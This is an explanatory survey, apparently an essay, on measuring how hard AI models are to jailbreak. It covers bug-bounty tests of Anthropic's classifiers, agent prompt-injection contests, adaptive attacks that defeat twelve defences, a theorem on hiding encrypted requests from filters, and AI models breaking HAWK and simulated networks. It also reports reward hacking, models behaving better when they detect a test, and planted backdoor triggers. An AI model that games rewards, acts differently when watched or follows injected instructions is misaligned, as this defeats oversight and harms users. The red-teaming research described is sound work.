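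Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless replies as harmful, 63 percent of requests will seem to have succeeded after 100 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a case in which researchers sent unchanged requests several times. Their success rate was 100 percent when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when a language model evaluated the answers, and about 42 percent by an informal manual review. The model did give harmful answers to some requests it had earlier refused, but to far fewer than the judge that looked for refusal phrases had counted.

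### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test thousands of prompts before release and then receive billions afterward. If no tested prompt produces a harmful reply, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use that information.

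Their method relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal every time in a short test may still have a chance of one in 10,000. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
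4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, explains why the line is straight in these units. Suppose the figure is 0.001 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.01 percent for the worst in 1,000. Extending the line gives about 0.06 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 0.3 percent for the worst in 100,000.

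Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, this figure was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the estimate is still useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that nothing went wrong in testing.

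In most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of a single harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's probabilities without generating any replies, though many other sentences could do the same harm. In a smaller and more realistic test, they generated whole replies and counted those that contained a key term. They then predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right three times in four.

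The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest chance that a reply to a real user's toxic prompt would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One reason such forecasts fail is that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred.

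Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model further so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold. But no forecast from ordinary prompts can reveal a deliberately hidden trigger, such as one an attacker planted by tampering with the training data. Karger and Schell's trap door was hard for testers to find for the same reason.

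Other methods estimate the chance of rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces such replies more often. Each reply is then weighted by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method could estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5 percent chance of producing even one harmful reply in 500 tries.

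In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured failures in everyday use by analysing about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. To test a new model, they took conversations with an older one, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools.

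When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had usually predicted the direction of the change. On the kinds of content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on those prompts. Predicting exact rates was harder, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous release. The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

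These measurements are strong evidence about ordinary users but weaker evidence about attackers, who search for the rare prompts that work.

### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard can work perfectly. Vassilev, who works at NIST, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev models a safeguard as a checker that accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof, and first assumes that prompts can be any length.

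The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. If the checker could verify this statement for some x, a program could search all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and then output it. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it would therefore be shorter than n bits and still output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even where it is true.

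Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, and gives a second version of the theorem for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length. Neither proof supports this conclusion. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that writes it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no harmful prompt would get past it. All real filters may well be breakable, but the evidence for that comes from attacks rather than these proofs. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to evade a policy, and advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

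Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove something closer to the practical problem. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before the model sees them. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver must calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else must square a number t times in sequence, and extra computers do not help.

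In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking text. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not run long enough to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the text from an ordinary prompt.

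The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see its internal workings. It also needs a model built to find and decode these messages. The proof shows that such a model could exist, not that any current model behaves this way. An ordinary model would treat the text as innocent. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but point out that a seemingly contrived weakness in programs on Ethereum let thieves take more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason for caution about models from untrusted developers, who could in principle build in a decoder. But the theorem is little help in estimating how much work an outsider would need to get past the filters on a model without one.

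A second theorem covers filters that check the model's output, even if they have more computing time than the model. The harm in an answer also depends on a hidden puzzle, so the theorem applies when harm is extremely hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The theorem does not show that a filter would miss plain instructions for a weapon.

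Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no efficient filter works for every possible model. Their conclusion is broader: that external filters cannot make a model safe and that judgement has to be part of the model. Großmann similarly argues that mathematical limits on verification apply to the worst case, so verification may still succeed on restricted systems. Testers still have to attack a particular filter to find out how long it will hold up.

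### Looking inside models and limiting what they can do

Researchers can partly inspect how a model works. In interpretability, they study the internal values that a model calculates as it reads and writes, and try to work out what they represent. Biroli relies on earlier evidence that a single boundary among these values separates safe from unsafe text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes making a model less safe by pushing such values in a chosen direction, so researchers can change them as well as observe them. Großmann cites monitors that look for misbehaviour in a model's internal workings as well as in its words. A red team with this kind of access can learn more from each prompt, including how close a refused request came to succeeding. But finding the boundary does not reveal which of the 10¹⁰⁰ short prompts would cross it.

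Another approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL, a system for AI agents that read untrusted material such as emails and web pages. It splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against written security rules.

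When a user asks only for a summary of the day's mail, an instruction planted in a message cannot make the system forward the whole mailbox, because the program has no step for forwarding mail and the model that reads the message cannot add one. This holds even if the planted text completely fools that model. The reference monitor of the 1970s relied on a similar idea.

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, provided the software and the rules are correct. It does not ensure that what the user reads is true, so a planted message could still make a summary misleading. It also does not stop a user from jailbreaking the model. On a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its guarantee in force, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. Someone has to write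 the rules, and strict ones may interrupt users so often that they approve requests without reading them. Großmann cites researchers who argue that fixed rules for agents will always either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

### Where the analogy with software breaks

Training a model to refuse a new jailbreak changes parameters that also affect its other answers, whereas a programmer can correct a single routine. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safeguards, and even training on harmless examples weakened them. Such side effects are hard to foresee. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents more than 5,000 questions, across 17 models and 16 kinds of failure, about which failures a given set of training data will cause. It reports that leading language models are not naturally good at answering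 them. A red team therefore has to repeat its old attacks after each fix, as well as try new ones.

A model may also detect a test and behave better than usual, which a cipher cannot do. This was one reason Williams and colleagues used real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often during such tests. Some attacks may therefore fail in a laboratory only because the model detected the test.

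Red-team results also go out of date faster for models than for an unchanging cipher such as AES. Williams and colleagues studied conversations from four successive OpenAI models, all in use between August 2025 and March 2026. A red team's failure to break the first model was weak evidence about the fourth, which had different parameters and possibly new abilities. Attackers lose less when a new model appears, since a method that works on one model often works on others.

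## Measuring how hard AI models are to break, 2024 to 2026

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) reported that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. Whether a model could be broken therefore did not distinguish good safeguards from poor ones, so testers began to measure how much skill, time and money a break took, much as laboratories had certified locks that resisted picking for ten minutes.

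### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Many of these tests concern universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explained in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these matter more than isolated successes because a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a full answer to each of ten steps has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. This assumes the attacker cannot fill the gaps from a textbook or another model. The answers could be valuable, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems in chemistry and biology.

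Anthropic's defence put two filters around a model. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the reply token by token and could stop it partway through. To train the filters, the developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples from it.

To test a prototype, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. It told them how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a report that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards on a checklist of relevant details. Attackers learned which answers had passed and could usually try once more.

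None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. Anthropic paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warned that the estimate may be too high because the attackers reported their own hours.

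The prototype would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A filter that strict will stop many attacks because it stops so much else, so the test was weak evidence about any product the company could sell. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. They did not count it, which is reasonable in a test of the filter alone. A red team testing the whole product would have counted it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

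From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Since 339 is also the number who passed the first of the eight questions, the count probably leaves out people who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one method, from a two-person team, to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The company had announced prizes on the third day and paid the four a total of $55,000.

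The public test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

The two results are compatible. By the 3/n rule, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about one per 1,600 hours. The public test produced one in 3,700 hours, which is well within that bound. The first test did not show that a universal jailbreak was unlikely in another few thousand hours.

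#### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported paid tests of four later systems. A flaw counted as high-risk if one attack got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. An attack that did this for all eight counted as universal.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
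|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The first row covers the original design after Anthropic made it practical. The prototype had withstood its test but blocked nearly half of all traffic. Four universal jailbreaks defeated the practical version, which refused less than 0.1 percent of traffic.

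The production version starts with a probe, which takes a weighted sum of values the model calculates as it writes. This adds almost no computation, because the model calculates those values anyway. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of conversations to a second filter, a small language model that reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours.

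The production version has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one high-risk flaw. A system exactly as weak as the separate filters would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the series. The evidence that the production version is cheaper to run and refuses fewer harmless requests than the prototype is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than the two earlier systems.

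### The 2025 agent contest

An AI agent can use tools, such as email or a payment system, so an attacker may make it take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, without knowing which model they faced. Participants tried to make the agent break the rules of each job, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated system judged each attempt, and experts from the British and American institutes reviewed appeals.

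Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got more than 62,000 policy violations. Every model broke repeatedly. The prize fund was $171,800, so the organisers paid about $2.80 per violation, not counting the value of the participants' time.

Prompt injection led to a violation in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests to the agent. Agents that read email from strangers are exposed to this kind of attack.

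The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try made the model break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the jobs, depending on the model, and ten tries did so in nearly 100 percent for most models. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because the organisers had already discarded the failed attacks. They measure how well known attacks transfer, which matters because criminals share methods, but not how hard it is to invent a new attack.

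Bigger and more capable models were not reliably safer. In data from the same collaboration, Davies found that capability scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credited most of the progress in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, and saw no sign yet that greater capability alone would solve the problem.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in a later contest on prompt injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and again every model had failures. The results were published in March 2026.

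### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The contest showed how often people could break complete agents. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 individual defences, covering a wide range of techniques, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They applied the adaptive-attack standard from research on image classifiers, and complained that designers of language-model defences had mostly gone back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks.

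| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the strongest adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% success against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the others |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% success against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
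| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; 95% success against MELON |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent against a standard set of prompt injections, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96 percent in the same simulated setting. When they tried that set's fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate was as low as 1 percent, so a customer who saw only the results from fixed attacks would have thought these defences excellent.

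In the test of MELON, an automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defence, and 95 percent of the time when given the published paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only a minority of the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing it would take to break. They considered a defence insecure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is the right test for a claim that a defence solves the problem, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know which criminals could afford the attack. Some attackers also saw a filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider often could not. The results do not contradict Anthropic's, since most of these filters were much smaller models than the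 ones protecting Claude.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

#### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried to rate every model on one scale, in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in June and July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

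Each attack was first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
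|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models, including the two that broke easily in other domains. Earlier Claude and GPT models also resisted the search in every domain. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 in every domain except biology, so newer models were not always safer.

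Timm and colleagues used automatic judges and checked them against human verdicts on 600 replies. The judges counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. If the miss rate were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. The true number of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is therefore probably higher than the number reported. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because people checked 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no real jailbreaks.

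#### Gray Swan's tracker

The models that FAR.AI tested already have successors, some of which appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026 it had reports on 78 models. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
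| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.4 percent would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries. But a single success is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak, so these figures do not show that the newest GPT models are weaker than the one that withstood attack in July.

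#### Expert hours at the UK institute

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Davies reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. In another comparison, it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. FAR.AI's results for biology fit this pattern, and the likely reason is that developers have put the most work into guarding against the dangers they fear most. A long jailbreak time for biology is therefore weak evidence that a model has strong safeguards against fraud, for example.

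Davies also found that models with published parameters were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that runs its own model can put filters around it, but someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

Seven hours is a real obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group, which needs to find a method only once. That is also how long experts took, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed, unless an expert shares the method.

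### People and automated attackers

Automated attacks on language models mostly follow the same loop. A program generates prompts, scores the target's replies, and uses the most promising prompts to guide the next round. In one version, a language model rewrites the best prompts each round. In another, reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's parameters, as in DeepMind's work with Gopher.

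People still broke defences more often than these programs did in 2025. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on a selection of defences and tasks. The search succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the participants in all of them. The comparison favours people somewhat, because a case counted for them if any participant succeeded. But defenders also face many attackers, and an automated test would have missed almost a third of the cases.

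In FAR.AI's test, about 77 percent of a single expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of random attacks. For Gemini, the figures were 46 and 2 percent. The expert mostly did better against weak points that random search had already exposed, and Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise made the attacks more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness. Their design made that result likely because the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the random search. An expert who could invent techniques might have found other kinds of weakness.

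Automation mainly lowers the cost of each attempt. FAR.AI's averages imply it spent about $3,700 on its entire random search against Grok and $5,000 on its search against Gemini. Anthropic paid $95,000 for a test of one prototype, and would have to pay people again to test the next. A developer can afford to run an automated test on every new release, which helps catch old weaknesses that have returned. The low price also helps attackers, who can reuse a toolkit on whichever model is weakest.

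A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a test over time, because developers can train a model to pass it without making the model much safer against new attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason and collects new attacks through its contests. Automated attackers may also learn to fool an automatic judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

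### Why the results are hard to compare

The tests measured attackers' effort in hours of expert time, attempts in a contest or dollars of computing, which have no common unit. They also gave attackers different help and set different goals.

| Test | What counted as success | What attackers had | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's | A description of the system and feedback on a first submission | Hours |
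| Anthropic's public test | Eight detailed answers | An automatic grader | Hours |
| Agent contest | One broken rule | Live feedback from an unnamed model | Attempts |
| Nasr and colleagues | The attacker's goal in each benchmark | Up to full knowledge of the defence | Computing, without a price |
| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% of the requests in a domain | A toolkit of fixed attacks | Dollars |

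Even within one test, the success rate can depend on whether researchers calculate it per attempt or per user session. In the agent contest, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but the organisers' own average, which counts successes per session, was 12.7 percent. Both figures are correct because a user could make many attempts in one session.

Hours are also an ambiguous measure. The four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's separate filters took an average of 27 hours, counting only the people who succeeded. The public test's figure of 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak includes the time of everyone who failed. The first kind of figure suggests how long a talented attacker might need, and the second how much total effort it takes to produce a break.

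FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak a model depend heavily on the formula used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's announcement, says that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300, and that Grok's weakest domain, cyber attacks, cost only $24. These figures are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives a second estimate, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works reliably. By that method, jailbreaking Grok for cyber attacks costs $206, the highest of the four domains in which it broke, and jailbreaking Gemini costs at least $307 in every domain. The models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

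Conversation length can also change the ranking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, tested the same closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells AI security products, but its finding fits Anthropic's 2022 experiment with paid workers, in which sample conversations that had helped on fixed tests did not protect against people who could adapt after each reply.

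A jailbreak may also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 and 49 percent under two kinds of jailbreak. A judge who checks only whether an answer looks detailed will therefore count some wrong answers as successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues did not check accuracy, but they cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy shrank as models became more capable.

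### What "held" means when the budget ran out

When a red team stops without finding a universal jailbreak, its result is what statisticians call censored. The team knows that finding one would have taken longer than the time it spent, but not how much longer. Similarly, if a factory tests a light bulb for 1,000 hours and it is still burning at the end, the factory knows only that the bulb lasts more than 1,000 hours.

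FAR.AI estimates that if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it with the group's toolkit would cost more than $14,200. The calculation applies the 3/n rule to the failed random attacks, which gives a minimum for the average cost of finding a successful one. FAR.AI reports the same figure wherever its search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini on biology, so the figure reflects the size of the test and cannot show which of these safeguards is strongest.

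The $14,200 figure is also a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true average were $14,200 and each attack had the same small chance of success, an attacker who spent $1,420 would have nearly a 10 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and FAR.AI acknowledges that its result is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The two models that withstood the attacks in the sample had therefore not faced the ones most likely to break them.

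Paid testers made 569,000 attempts to break Anthropic's system, which uses a lightweight filter followed by a stronger one, without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid program soon found several, though this took a lot of work and automated tools.

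## AI systems as the attackers, 2025 and 2026

By 2026, AI models were doing the traditional work of red teams, breaking into networks and finding flaws in software and ciphers. This affects every system that people trust because earlier attackers failed to break it.

On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees attack skill increasingly as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. A developer may therefore produce a model skilled at attacks without trying to.

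### How an AI model weakened HAWK

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone who recovers the key can forge signatures. A large quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, so in 2022 NIST asked for new ones that would resist it. HAWK was submitted by an international team, some of whom worked at Leiden University (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

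NIST relied on public attacks to test the candidates, as it had for AES. In December 2025, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025) encouraged cryptographers on NIST's behalf to keep attacking them. NIST ended the second round in May 2026 by announcing *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), and HAWK was still among the nine.

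The following month, Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical objects behind HAWK. Several copies of the model read published research, ran computations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher mostly helped organise the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

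A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK's has hundreds of dimensions. HAWK relies on the difficulty of working out how to rotate one lattice onto another of the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack. They had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos Preview found one.

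The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A key has n bits of strength if the best attack takes 2ⁿ steps, so halving 128 bits of strength would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server. Larger keys are still impractical to break. Doubling their size would restore the lost strength but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

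Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had known about the attack since June, so the 17 hours do not show how long they needed to assess it.

Attackers had broken other candidates late in NIST's contests, including SIKE, a scheme in an earlier contest that could be broken in an hour on a laptop. People might therefore have found the flaw in HAWK without an AI model. But two years of expert review had missed it, and a non-specialist with a model found it in about a week. Anthropic chose which results to publish, so the case does not show how often such searches succeed.

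AES held up much better against Mythos Preview. The model made the best attack of one kind 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still reached only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, the same number as the best attacks in 2000. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

The first runs against AES produced nothing, and the model wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Someone who stopped after the first runs could have reported that AES had withstood a leading AI model, even though the model failed partly because of poor prompting.

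### The UK institute's simulated networks

UK AISI tests AI attackers on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. In one range, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

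The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted way in, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The model started with a network connection but no password, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows computers.

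The table combines the institute's figures with later ones from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
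| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate at about 78 percent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

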